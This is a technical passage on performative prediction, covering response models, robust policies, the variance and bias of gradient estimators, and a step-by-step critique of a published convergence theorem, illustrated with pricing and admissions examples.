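These figures compare guarantees, not actual performance, and the true constants could shift them by orders of magnitude. Even so, a seller setting a single margin gains nothing from a wrong model in this calculation, because the two rates are the same when d = 1. An institution with ten parameters will rarely collect enough data for the bandit to catch up with a decent model. Finite-difference methods, which look only for local improvements, are a stronger alternative to the model than the bandit is.

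Lin and Zrnic tested the plug-in method on simulated responses. In one experiment, the data shifted by a linear plus a quadratic function of the policy's 5 or 10 parameters, and the fitted model left out the quadratic part. In another, people changed five features at a cost that rose with the power 2, 2.5 or 3 of the change, and the fitted model always used the power 2. Consistent with the theory, excess risk fell quickly towards zero when the model was correct, but levelled off after a quick fall when it was wrong. Derivative-free search improved slowly, and retraining that ignored the response soon settled on a worse policy than the plug-in method did. The performative gradient method of Izzo and colleagues, tested only in the first experiment, was also slow, because its numerical estimate of the response is unstable with more than one parameter.

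A version with real credit card records gave similar patterns, though the gap in accuracy between the plug-in method and retraining was smaller. The reactions were still simulated, and the wrong models were similar to the true one. It would be useful to test the method on reactions the modeller did not anticipate.

The comparison also leaves out losses during exploration, because the plug-in method deploys a separate random policy for every data point but excess risk measures only the policy chosen at the end. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge a different problem, that a coarse model may represent some demographic groups badly. They suggest more flexible families, such as neural networks, for institutions with plenty of data and little idea of how people respond.

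### Preparing for the worst response

An institution that doubts its model can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable response it considers plausible. Suppose the seller who has always charged 4 and sold 6 units thinks demand could be either 10 − θ or 14 − 2θ. Profit is lower under the second curve at margins above 4, and lower under the first at margins below 4. The worst-case profit is therefore highest at a margin of exactly 4, where the seller earns 24 under either curve. By continuing to charge 4, the seller gives up a profit of 1 if the first curve is true and 0.5 if the second is. But if customers do not react to the margin at all, the seller could earn 60 by charging 10, and gives up 36 by staying at 4.

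Xue and Sun (2024) turn this idea into a general method in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*. They consider all distribution maps within a radius ρ of the fitted map at every policy, and choose the policy that minimises the highest performative risk among them. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the true map lies within the radius, a policy's true risk is no higher than its worst-case risk.

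The search over infinitely many maps reduces to a search for one extra number m:

worst-case risk = minimum over m > 0 of [m log E(exp(loss/m)) + mρ],

where the average is over the fitted map. The exponential gives extra weight to people on whom the policy does badly. The institution can alternate between finding the best m and the best policy, using any existing method for the second step.

If the seller's daily demand is normal with standard deviation σ, the worst map within the radius lowers mean demand by k = σ√(2ρ), which follows from an example in Xue and Sun. The seller therefore subtracts k units from predicted sales before choosing a margin. The table compares the wrong offline model, 9 − 0.5θ, with the correct one, 10 − θ.

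| Units subtracted (k) | Margin with the wrong model | Actual profit | Margin with the correct model | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 24.8 |
| 2.3 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |

Moderate caution prevents most of the loss from the wrong model and costs the seller little if the model was right. Too much caution costs the seller money in both cases. A radius of k = 2.3 is just large enough to include the true demand at the margin the seller ends up choosing, and Xue and Sun's excess-risk bound requires no more than that. This margin is 6.67, the same as with fresh data.

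Caution helps here because the model was too optimistic about high margins. It hurts when the seller overestimates the response. A seller who believes demand is 12 − 2θ sets a margin of 3 and earns 21, but subtracting 4 units from estimated demand lowers the margin to 2 and the profit to 16. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the robust method can keep the true risk low even under large misspecification, but whether it does depends on the direction of the error as well as on the radius.

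Xue and Sun tested the method on credit records with simulated responses. In one test, the model assumed a response strength of 0.5 while the true strength varied around that value. A larger radius made results more even across the possible strengths and improved the worst case, especially when the range of strengths was wide, but the benefit shrank beyond a certain radius. In another test, the bank had made too few deployments. It had tried changing the weights of only two of the nine features, and its model assumed no response in the other seven. The ordinary optimum did better when that assumption was true, but the robust policy had the better worst case when the error was moderate or large.

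The radius ρ is hard to choose, because an institution that knew how wrong its model was could usually improve the model. Xue and Sun suggest that the institution either list the responses it wants protection against and find the smallest radius that covers them at the resulting policy, or compare several radii on a small sample from the population it cares about. They tested the second procedure in a simulation where 20% of people belonged to a minority whose outcomes followed a different pattern. With a sample of 125 people whose group membership was known, they could choose a radius that kept the minority's risk within about 25% of the majority's, though this raised the overall risk.

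The choice of distance also limits which errors are covered. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if values with zero probability under the model have positive probability in the true population. If a model spreads test scores smoothly but a tenth of applicants score exactly 60, no finite radius around the model includes the true population. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points would have to move to make the two distributions match, allows for such spikes. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) uses it with a radius that can vary with the policy. But its algorithms look for stable policies, so they protect against sampling error in each batch and leave out the response term. The paper lists four earlier Wasserstein methods that aim for the performatively optimal policy instead.

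## Why gradient estimates are noisy

Even with a correct response model, an institution averages over a limited number of people, so each gradient estimate differs from the true gradient by a random amount. The size of this error depends on the formula used as well as the sample. In the pricing example, three unbiased estimates of the same response term have variances of 675, 50 and 0.

### Three estimates of one response term

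Suppose the seller charges a margin of θ = 5, and daily demand is z = 10 − θ + e = 5 + e, where the noise e is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The seller knows that each extra unit of margin reduces demand by one unit, so the true response term is −5.

The log-density of demand is −(z − 10 + θ)²/2 plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to θ, the score function, is −(z − 10 + θ) = −e. The score-function form multiplies this by the day's profit, 5z:

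5z × (−e) = −5(5 + e)e = −25e − 5e².

The average is −5, as it should be, because e² averages 1. The variance is 25² × 1 + 5² × 2 = 675, because e has variance 1, e² has variance 3 − 1 = 2 (e⁴ averages 3), and the two are uncorrelated (e³ averages 0).

Most of this noise comes from the term −25e. A day with 6 sales gives an estimate of −30, and a day with 4 sales gives +20. Subtracting the mean profit of 25 from each day's profit removes the term:

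(5z − 25) × (−e) = −5e².

The average is still −5, but the variance is now 25 × 2 = 50. The number subtracted is called a baseline.

The push-forward form gives 5 × (−1) = −5 every day, with no variance.

| Form | Estimate from one day | Variance | Days needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | −25e − 5e² | 675 | 2,700 |
| Score function with baseline | −5e² | 50 | 200 |
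| Push-forward | −5 | 0 | 1 |

The plain score-function estimate gets noisier as customers' demand varies less. If demand has variance σ², the estimate has variance 625/σ² + 50, which is 62,550 when σ is 0.1. With the baseline, the variance is 50 whatever the value of σ.

All three calculations assume the slope of demand is known. An error of 0.1 in that slope shifts each average by 0.5, and slopes estimated from trial deployments are noisy. The zero in the table therefore means only that the push-forward form adds no further noise in this example. A seller who trusts the normal distribution can do equally well with the score function by computing its average from the fitted distribution instead of from individual days, as *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* recommends.

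### Why a baseline adds no bias

Subtracting a constant b from the payoff changes the average of the estimate by −b times the average of the score function. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, gives the short proof that this average is zero:

E[∂ log p/∂θ] = ∫ (∂ log p/∂θ) p dz

= ∫ ∂p/∂θ dz

= ∂/∂θ ∫ p dz

= ∂/∂θ (1) = 0.

Probabilities add up to one, so the increases and decreases caused by a policy change cancel. The third line of the proof moves the derivative outside the integral. That step is invalid in the earlier example of data spread evenly between 0 and θ, so subtracting b there shifts the estimate by b/θ.

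The baseline also must not depend on the data point it is applied to. If the seller uses the average profit of the same n days, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average, which shrinks it by 1% for 100 days. The seller can avoid this by computing each day's baseline from the other days.

The variance is a quadratic function of b, with its minimum at

b = E[payoff × score²] / E[score²].

In the example, the best constant baseline is exactly the mean profit. If demand is instead Poisson with mean 5, the best constant is 30 and the mean profit is 25, but the two give similar variances. The variance is 230 without a baseline, 55 with the mean profit and 50 with the best constant.

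The proof assumes the true score function s. With a learned response model, the estimated score ŝ no longer averages zero over the real population, and the gradient bias becomes E[(payoff − b)(ŝ − s)], which depends on the baseline b. In the college example, 40% of applicants report a high score, the payoffs are 1.2 for high scorers and 0.2 for the rest, and the true response term is 0.5. If the classifier estimates the share of high scorers as 50% but estimates its slope correctly, the average estimate is 0.36 without a baseline and 0.48 with the mean payoff of 0.6 subtracted. A badly chosen baseline could increase the bias instead. Chen and colleagues use no baseline in their gradient estimate, so a sensible one might reduce both its bias and its variance.

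### The push-forward form in many dimensions

Cyffers and colleagues worked out how the comparison changes with the number of features d. In their example, the data are normally distributed, the policy shifts their mean, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and the data. The table gives the per-person variance of each component of the response term when each feature has variance 1, its mean moves one for one with θ, and the data are centred on θ.

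| Features | Score function | With the best baseline | Push-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,652 | 51 | 1 |

The first column grows with the square of d because the loss sums the noise from all the features, and the estimate multiplies that sum by each feature's score. These figures come from exact formulas rather than measurements. When the data are not centred on θ, the score-function variances rise further, but the push-forward variance stays the same.

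One experiment used seven features, two of which responded to the policy, and 1,000 people per round. Training with the score function became unstable when the features varied little, as the seller's calculation would suggest. When it did converge, it converged more slowly than training with the push-forward form.

In this example, the score-function estimate is unbiased only if the original data are normally distributed. The push-forward estimate does not assume normality, but it does require a differentiable, invertible map and a loss that is differentiable with respect to the data.

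The push-forward form can be noisier than the score function. It uses the slope of the payoff, whereas the score function uses the level, so the score function is less noisy when the payoff swings rapidly between modest values. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* concludes that no ranking holds in every case. One of its test cases is the payoff cos(kz) with normally distributed z. When z has a variance of 1 and k = 10, the push-forward estimate has a variance of about 50 and the score-function estimate has a variance of about 0.5.

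### Smoother responses trade noise for bias

The push-forward form wrongly gives a response term of zero when people make yes-or-no choices, such as whether to retake a test. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the observed variance is also zero at jumps like these between yes and no, so the error can't be detected from noise in the estimates.

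Suppose each applicant studies only if a high score raises their chance of admission by more than a personal threshold t. Thresholds lie between 0 and 1 with density 6t(1 − t), and a high score currently raises the chance of admission by 0.5. Raising it by one more percentage point increases the share of applicants who study by about 1.5 percentage points, but the slope of each applicant's own response is zero.

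To get a usable slope, the college can replace each applicant's jump with a ramp of width w, along which the probability of studying rises steadily from 0 to 1. Applicants whose ramp includes the current advantage contribute a slope of 1/w, and everyone else contributes nothing. If a fitted cost model supplies the thresholds of 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| Width of ramp | Average estimate (true value 1.5) | Standard error | Typical total error |
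|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.500 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.495 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.455 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. A narrow ramp describes each applicant well but uses only the few who are close to their threshold. A wide ramp uses more applicants, but many of their thresholds give little information about behaviour at 0.5. The best width here is about 0.27. With 100,000 applicants it falls to about 0.11, so more data justify less smoothing, but the best width shrinks slowly.

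A very narrow ramp can make a wrong gradient estimate look precise. With a ramp width of 0.001 and 100 applicants per sample, 86% of samples have no applicant on the ramp. In those samples the college gets an estimate of zero with no spread, while the remaining samples give estimates of 10 or more. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias and warn against choosing between the two forms of the gradient by their observed variance alone. They propose a weighted mixture of both, with a check on its accuracy.

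Cyffers and colleagues accept a similar bias when they learn the shift from successive deployments. They add a penalty that keeps the estimated shift near zero at first, so early updates almost ignore the response instead of relying on an unreliable estimate. In their simulations this worked about as well as knowing the true shift, though they have no proof that it converges. Smoothing also does less harm when people misjudge their chances, because a gradual response then describes their behavior more accurately.

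### Rare reports

In the strategic policy gradient, the score function divides by the probability of what each person reported. Suppose a share p of otherwise identical applicants report the top level, and this share rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point in their chance of admission. The payoff is 1 at the top level and 0 elsewhere. Each top-level applicant then contributes 0.5/p to the response term and the others contribute nothing, so the contributions have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25(1/p − 1).

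In a round of 3,000 applicants, the standard error of the gradient estimate is 0.01 if 40% report the top level, 0.09 if 1% do and 0.29 if 0.1% do. In the last case the estimate depends on about three people, and in one round out of twenty nobody reports the top level and the estimate is zero. Subtracting the mean payoff as a baseline helps little here. When 1% report the top level, it lowers the variance per applicant only from 24.8 to 24.3. Subtracting the best constant, 0.99, would remove the noise, but only because this example has two payoffs and two scores.

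Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every report has at least some minimum positive probability under any offer, which they consider unavoidable because the gradient contains a logarithm. They point out that the assumption holds if a few people never change their feature, or if the institution leaves a random few uninformed about its policy, though the second option reduces transparency. Their main simulation violates the assumption, because once treatment is available only at the top level, everyone moves up to it and the lower levels have probability zero.

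The institution can avoid the division when the feature takes only a few values. For each applicant, it can add up (payoff at level w) × (slope of the predicted probability of w) over all levels, instead of using only the level the applicant reported. In the example this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.5 for everyone, with no noise. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. *GradInf* (2026) builds gradient estimators on an approximate version of this principle, and one of them had up to a hundred times less variance than standard methods in a model of a queue. However, the sum requires treatment effects at levels that hardly anyone reports.

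### Estimated treatment effects

Estimating treatment effects precisely requires enough treated and untreated people. Suppose 100 applicants to a college have the same features and their outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If the college admits half of them, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.2. If it admits 98, only two rejected applicants are left for comparison and the standard error is 0.71. Gradient ascent tends to push treatment probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the data become less informative as the policy improves. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the loans it approves.

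An error in an estimated treatment effect also affects everyone with the same features and enters both parts of the gradient. In the college example, overestimating the effect for high scorers by 0.2 raises the direct term by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the response term by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. A larger round of applicants doesn't average this error out unless the college also uses their outcomes to refit the effects. Chen and colleagues train their estimate during the warm-up, when relatively few people report the levels that matter later. Noise in the warm-up data then acts as a fixed bias for the rest of training.

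### One average per deployment

Chen and colleagues object that a method can lose precision by reducing each deployment to a single average, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a college has 30 rounds of 3,000 applicants. The advantage from a high score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across applicants, but its average has a standard deviation of only 0.02 across rounds. A variable that is 1 if an applicant gets a high score and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

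The standard error of an estimated slope is the noise divided by the spread of the offers and by the square root of the number of observations. With individual records, it is 0.5/(0.2 × √90,000) = 0.008. With round averages, the noise falls to 0.5/√3,000 = 0.009, but the spread falls to 0.02 and only 30 observations remain, so the standard error is 0.009/(0.02 × √30) = 0.08, ten times as large. The college would need 100 times as many rounds to match the precision of the individual records.

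This advantage exists only if individual offers vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants, unlike the offers to schools A and B in the earlier example. A seller with one public price loses nothing by averaging, because every customer faces the same offer.

### Reusing old data

An institution could also reduce noise by adding data from earlier deployments. Those data come from a different population, so it has to reweight them. The importance weight of a data point z is

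w = p(z; new policy) / p(z; old policy),

and the weighted average over the old data equals the ordinary average under the new policy. The catch is that a few old data points may carry nearly all the weight. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of w² minus 1 and has no upper limit.

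If the seller wants to estimate demand at a margin of 5 from old records, and demand is again normal with variance 1, the average of w² is exp(d²), where d is the difference between the margins. Dividing the number of old days by this average gives a rough measure of how many new days they are worth:

| Old margin | Average of w² | Value of 10,000 old days, in new days |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.3 | 7,788 |
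| 4 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 3 | 55 | 183 |
| 2 | 8,103 | 1.2 |

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. If the seller takes the square roots of the weights for the data from a margin of 2 and rescales them to add up to one, the 10,000 days are as informative as about 1,050 equally weighted days. But the weighted average is now 6.5 units, which is the demand at a margin of 3.5, while demand at a margin of 5 is only 5 units.

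Reweighting comes from reinforcement learning, where it is easier. The unknown probabilities that govern a robot's surroundings are the same under any policy, so they cancel from the ratio and leave only the policy's own probabilities, which the programmer knows. When people react to a policy, their response probabilities differ between numerator and denominator and don't cancel. The institution has to estimate the ratio with its response model, and the model's bias carries into the estimate. A bank might adjust only for its new approval probabilities and ignore the change in who applies. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in reinforcement learning, which is common because it is easy to compute, but biased.

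### Snapshots of the whole population

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, use old data to reduce noise without weights. Their method works on the direct term. From time to time the institution takes a snapshot: it deploys a policy θ̃, observes all n people and computes the exact average gradient of the loss. It then makes a series of small updates. For each, it deploys the current policy θ, observes one random person's data z, and uses the estimate

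(gradient at θ on z) − (gradient at θ̃ on z) + (average gradient from the snapshot).

The first two parts use the same person, so most of the individual noise cancels as long as θ stays close to θ̃. The second part uses data produced by θ and the third uses data produced by θ̃, so people's reactions can keep these two parts from cancelling on average and bias the estimate. Without those reactions, the estimate would be unbiased.

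Suppose the loss is (θ − z)²/2, whose gradient is θ − z, and the data z have mean θ/2. At a snapshot θ̃ = 2, the data have mean 1 and the mean gradient is 1. At θ = 1.6, the estimate is (1.6 − z) − (2 − z) + 1 = 0.6. Because z cancels, the estimate has no noise from which person is sampled. But the true direct term is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the estimate differs from it because the institution is in effect still training on the snapshot's population.

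The benchmark for this method is Li and Wai (2024), *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. They proved that an institution that deploys after every single-sample update comes close to a policy whose direct term is zero, even if the loss is not convex. After T updates, their bound on the average squared direct term is the sum of a part that shrinks as 1/√T and a remainder that grows with the gradient noise and the population's sensitivity ε. Xie and colleagues improve the rate to 1/T. Their remainder, of order ε² + ε⁴, doesn't depend on the noise, but it also doesn't vanish as T grows. Li and Wai can also reduce their remainder by making several updates per deployment.

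In simulations with credit records, spam filters and handwritten digits, the new method reached smaller direct terms than single-sample updating for the same number of gradient evaluations. On the credit data, its advantage was greater when people reacted more strongly. Snapshots of 256 or 512 people worked almost as well as snapshots of everyone. But deploying a policy is harder for an institution than evaluating a gradient, and this method still deploys a new policy for every small update. According to Xie and colleagues' analysis, it can also be slower than single-sample updating when the population is very large and moderate accuracy is enough.

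The method also searches for a stable policy, and the seller's stable policy is the ruinous one. Xie and colleagues leave optimal policies to future work.

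## Bounds on the error of the gradient

A standard error gives the typical size of the noise in a gradient estimate. To judge whether a step is likely to improve the policy, an institution may also want a limit on the error that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Concentration bounds give such a limit for the noise, but limiting the gradient bias as well requires assumptions about the response model. Chen and colleagues try to limit both in a convergence theorem for the strategic policy gradient, but their proof has gaps, two of them serious.

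### Limits on sampling noise

Suppose each of n people contributes a vector to the gradient estimate, with one entry per policy parameter. Let μ be the average these contributions would have in an unlimited sample, and suppose no contribution lies further than c from μ. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024), in *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces*, set out two inequalities for this case. Hoeffding's inequality says that

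probability that |sample average − μ| ≥ r is at most 2 exp(−nr²/(2c²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for r shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|sample average − μ| ≤ c √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ², the average squared distance of a contribution from μ. It replaces the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality with

2 exp(−nr²/(2σ² + 2rc/3)).

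The difference is large when reports are rare. In the earlier example, each applicant who reports the top level contributes 0.5/p, where p is the share of such applicants, and the true response term is 0.5. With 3,000 applicants, the 95% limits on the error are:

| Share reporting the top level | Hoeffding | Bernstein | 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
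| 0.1% | 25 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

When 1% report the top level, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error five times the size of the true term, because it uses only the largest possible contribution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this weakness with variables that are usually zero. Their sum should concentrate more tightly as nonzero values become rarer, but Hoeffding's bound stays the same. The values in the last column of the table are smaller still, but they rely on a normal approximation that is poor when only three people report the top level. Bernstein's bound holds for any sample size.

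An institution usually doesn't know σ². Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas prove a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the variance observed in the sample instead and gives nearly the same bound when the sample is large. The number of policy parameters doesn't appear in any of these inequalities, but it still affects the bounds because c and σ² measure the whole gradient vector and usually grow with its number of entries.

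All of these limits concern the distance to μ, the estimator's own average. The distance to the true gradient has a second part:

|estimate − true gradient| ≤ |estimate − μ| + |μ − true gradient|.

The second part of the error is the gradient bias, which a concentration bound does not limit. With enough days of sales, the seller whose wrong demand slope led to a margin of 6.67 can be almost certain that the estimated slope of profit is within 0.01 of its average of zero, but the true slope is −3.33.

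### The convergence theorem, step by step

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers the rounds after the warm-up, when the institution follows both terms of the gradient. It assumes that no treatment effect exceeds B in absolute value and that the gradient of performative value changes at a rate of at most l.

The argument starts with sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the noise in one round's estimate is at most κ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where κ is a constant. (The proof leaves out the square root at first and restores it later.)

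The institution estimates treatment effects on warm-up data, but later policies change which reports are common, so the average error of the estimates can grow. Chen and colleagues assume that every report has a probability of at least ι under any offer. Since no probability exceeds 1, a report can become at most 1/ι times as common as it was in the warm-up. An average error of ε_τ in the warm-up therefore becomes at most ε_τ/ι, or 20 times as large if ι is 0.05.

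The response model adds a further error. Let p be the true probability of a report and q the classifier's prediction. The error in the score function is

∇q/q − ∇p/p = (p − q)∇p/(pq) + (∇q − ∇p)/q.

The classifier's probabilities and their slopes must therefore both be accurate, and dividing by small probabilities magnifies errors in either. For the probabilities, Chen and colleagues start from the classifier's cross-entropy loss, whose excess over the lowest possible loss shrinks as n^(−1/2) under their assumptions. This excess equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, is at most the square root of half the divergence. An excess loss of 0.0002, for example, allows a distance of up to 0.01. Because of the square root,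 the bound on the distance shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

The proof then treats the error in the slopes as a constant multiple of the error in the probabilities. It combines this with the error in the treatment effects to get a number G_E that is meant to bound the gradient bias.

The last step follows gradient ascent over T rounds. For any step size η below 2/l, the theorem says that the smallest squared gradient |∇V|² among those rounds is at most

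[2B/T + |lη² − η| G_V G_E + (lη²/2)(G_E² + κ² log(1/δ)/n)] / (η − lη²/2),

where G_V bounds the true gradient. This becomes much simpler at η = 1/l. The part with G_V disappears, lη²/2 and the denominator both equal 1/(2l), and the bound is

4lB/T + G_E² + κ² log(1/δ)/n.

### How much data the bound asks for

To halve the bound on the gradient itself, the institution must divide each part of this sum by four. That takes four times as many rounds for the first part and four times as many people per round for the last. If the bias shrinks as n^(−1/4), the middle part requires 16 times as much data to train the classifier. The published algorithm collects that data only during the warm-up, so G_E stays the same however long the institution continues afterwards.

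The rate n^(−1/4) is pessimistic for simple models. If the true response belongs to a family with a few parameters, such as a logistic curve, the errors in the fitted probabilities and their slopes typically shrink as n^(−1/2). The general rate is slower because it relies on only weak assumptions about the shape of the response.

The constants are a bigger obstacle than the rate. Suppose the changeable feature has five levels, the institution knows the treatment effects exactly, and every constant except the floor ι equals 1. The theorem's bound on the bias is informative only if it is smaller than G_V, the theorem's own bound on the true gradient. Leaving out the part that depends on the confidence level, this takes roughly the following amounts of data:

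| Lowest probability of any report (ι) | People needed to train the classifier |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 million |
| 0.05 | 90 million |
| 0.01 | 1 trillion |

Chen and colleagues' synthetic test used 90,000 people in the warm-up. In their version with random choices of level, if treatment were offered only at the top level, one of the lower levels would have a probability of about 0.01, so the last row applies. The method still did well. The theorem may describe how errors shrink, but it can't explain why 90,000 people were enough.

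The bound also applies to the best of the T rounds, which the institution can't identify because it never sees the true gradient. But the proof bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds, so the same bound holds on average if the institution picks one of its policies at random.

### Small prediction errors with large slope errors

One of the serious gaps is in the step from errors in probabilities to errors in slopes. Chen and colleagues correctly prove a lemma about functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions with a norm that reflects roughness as well as size. The lemma shows that if two functions are close in this norm, their slopes are close too. But when they apply it to p and q, they replace the norm of p − q with the pointwise error |p − q|. Functions that are close in the norm are close at every point, but they can be close at every point without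 being close in the norm.

The small, fast ripple described earlier is a counterexample. If it becomes ten times lower and repeats ten times as often, the prediction error falls to a tenth but the slope error stays the same. Repeating this drives the prediction error to zero without improving the gradient. The ripple does show up in a norm that counts second or higher derivatives, which grows at least tenfold each time.

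This suggests a repair, which is to keep the norm of the fitted classifier below a fixed limit as the data grow. Liu and Li (2020), in *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators*, show that functions in such a space inherit derivatives from the kernel that defines it, and that the norm limits how large those derivatives can be. If p − q has m bounded derivatives, a standard inequality limits its average slope to a constant times

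(average prediction error)^(1 − 1/m),

as long as the training data contain offers spread over the whole range. Starting from a prediction error of order n^(−1/4), this gives:

| Bounded derivatives (m) | Slope error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 4 | n^(−3/16) | 40 times as much |
| No limit | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |

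The theorem's assumptions about the kernel guarantee two derivatives, so the repaired proof supports n^(−1/8) instead of n^(−1/4). Even the repaired proof doesn't cover the neural network in the experiments, because the network is built from functions with kinks, where second derivatives don't exist. A network with smooth activation functions would come closer to meeting the condition.

A direct analysis of the slopes would probably give better rates. Liu and Li study kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to data while penalising its norm, and estimate slopes by differentiating the fitted curve. For a broad class of smooth functions, the error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, and the same amount of smoothing works for both the curve and its slope. For a function of one variable with two bounded derivatives, the best possible rate for the slope is n^(−1/5). Their result covers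 ordinary regression and would have to be adapted to a classifier of reports.

### Offers the classifier has not seen

The other serious gap arises when the policy moves away from the warm-up. Chen and colleagues argue that the floor ι controls the classifier's error, because every report that occurs under a later policy also occurred in the warm-up. This reasoning works for treatment effects because they depend on the report and on people's fixed features, whose distribution never changes.

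However, the classifier takes the evaluation vector as input, and the policy changes that vector directly. Suppose high scorers had a chance of admission between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout the warm-up, and the new policy gives them a chance of 0.9. The classifier may be perfect between 0.4 and 0.6 and badly wrong at 0.9, even if every report has a probability of at least 0.1 under every offer. A valid proof would need a limit on how much more common any range of evaluation vectors can become. If no range becomes more than ten times as common as in the warm-up, the average prediction error grows at most tenfold.

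In the synthetic test, differences between people may have provided some of this overlap. Someone with effects of −4, −1.5, 1, 3.5 and 6 at the five levels faces offers close to (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) towards the end of the warm-up, but (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) under the best policy. Those last offers are new for this person, but people with a positive effect only at the top level already faced them in the warm-up, and the classifier pools everyone's data. An institution can check for such overlap by looking for warm-up applicants whose offers resembled the ones it is about to make.

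### Errors that are easier to repair

The theorem assumes that the average of τ̂ − τ is small, where τ̂ is the estimated treatment effect. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average without cancelling in the gradient. In the college example, 40% of applicants have high scores. If the college overestimates the treatment effect for high scorers by 0.3 and underestimates it for low scorers by 0.2, the average error is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. Yet in the slope with respect to high scorers' admission probability, the direct term is too large by 0.12 and the response term by 0.11, so the college estimates a slope of 1.53 instead of 1.30. The proof works if ε_τ instead bounds the average absolute error. This assumption isn't much more demanding, since theory for regression methods commonly bounds the squared error.

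The theorem also misstates how likely the bound is to hold. The sampling limit fails with probability at most δ₁ in each of T rounds, and the limit on the classifier's error fails with probability at most δ₂. Chen and colleagues say that the bound holds with probability 1 − Tδ₁δ₂. But the bound requires every limit to hold, so the failure probabilities must be added, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ₁ − δ₂. With 70 rounds and both probabilities at 0.05, the theorem's formula gives a failure rate of at most 17.5%, but the correct sum is above 1, so there is no guarantee. To keep the total at 5%, the institution can set δ₂ to 0.025 and δ₁ to 0.025/70. This multiplies the noise part of the bound by only about 2.6, because the bound depends on δ₁ through a logarithm.

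There is also a missing term in the ascent step. With b for the bias and ξ for the noise, the earlier inequality for biased gradient steps says that a step of size 1/l improves the value by at least

(1/(2l)) (|∇V|² − |b + ξ|²).

The proof in effect replaces |b + ξ|² with |b|² + |ξ|² and so leaves out 2b·ξ. If bias and noise both equal 0.1 and point the same way, the correct figure is 0.04 and the proof uses 0.02. Since |b + ξ|² never exceeds 2|b|² + 2|ξ|², the bound becomes valid if its last two parts are doubled:

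4lB/T + 2G_E² + 2κ² log(1/δ₁)/n.

This inequality doesn't require concavity, although Chen and colleagues list it among their assumptions. Concavity ensures that a policy whose gradient is nearly zero is nearly as good as any policy within a given distance. The objective for a neural network realistically isn't concave, and then the theorem guarantees at most a stationary point.

The probability floor is harder to drop. The exact responses in the main simulation violate it, as described earlier, and the bound on the bias is infinite when ι is zero. The simulation's good result therefore supports the method but not the theorem.

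### Data that depend on earlier rounds

Each policy depends on data from earlier rounds, so observations from different rounds aren't independent. This doesn't complicate the analysis of noise within a single later round, because the institution fixes the policy and the classifier before new applicants arrive. Given that policy and classifier, the applicants' contributions are independent of each other.

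Dependence can bias the estimate when the institution pools rounds and earlier data influenced what it tried later. Suppose a seller tests a new margin at which average sales in a batch of days are equally likely to be 4 or 6. If the first batch averages 4, the seller abandons the margin. If it averages 6, the seller runs a second batch and averages the two. The final estimate is 4 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time and 6 a quarter of the time, which averages 4.75 although true mean sales are 5. Each batch is unbiased on its own, but the seller collects more data only after a high first batch, so overestimates are partly corrected on average while underestimates remain.

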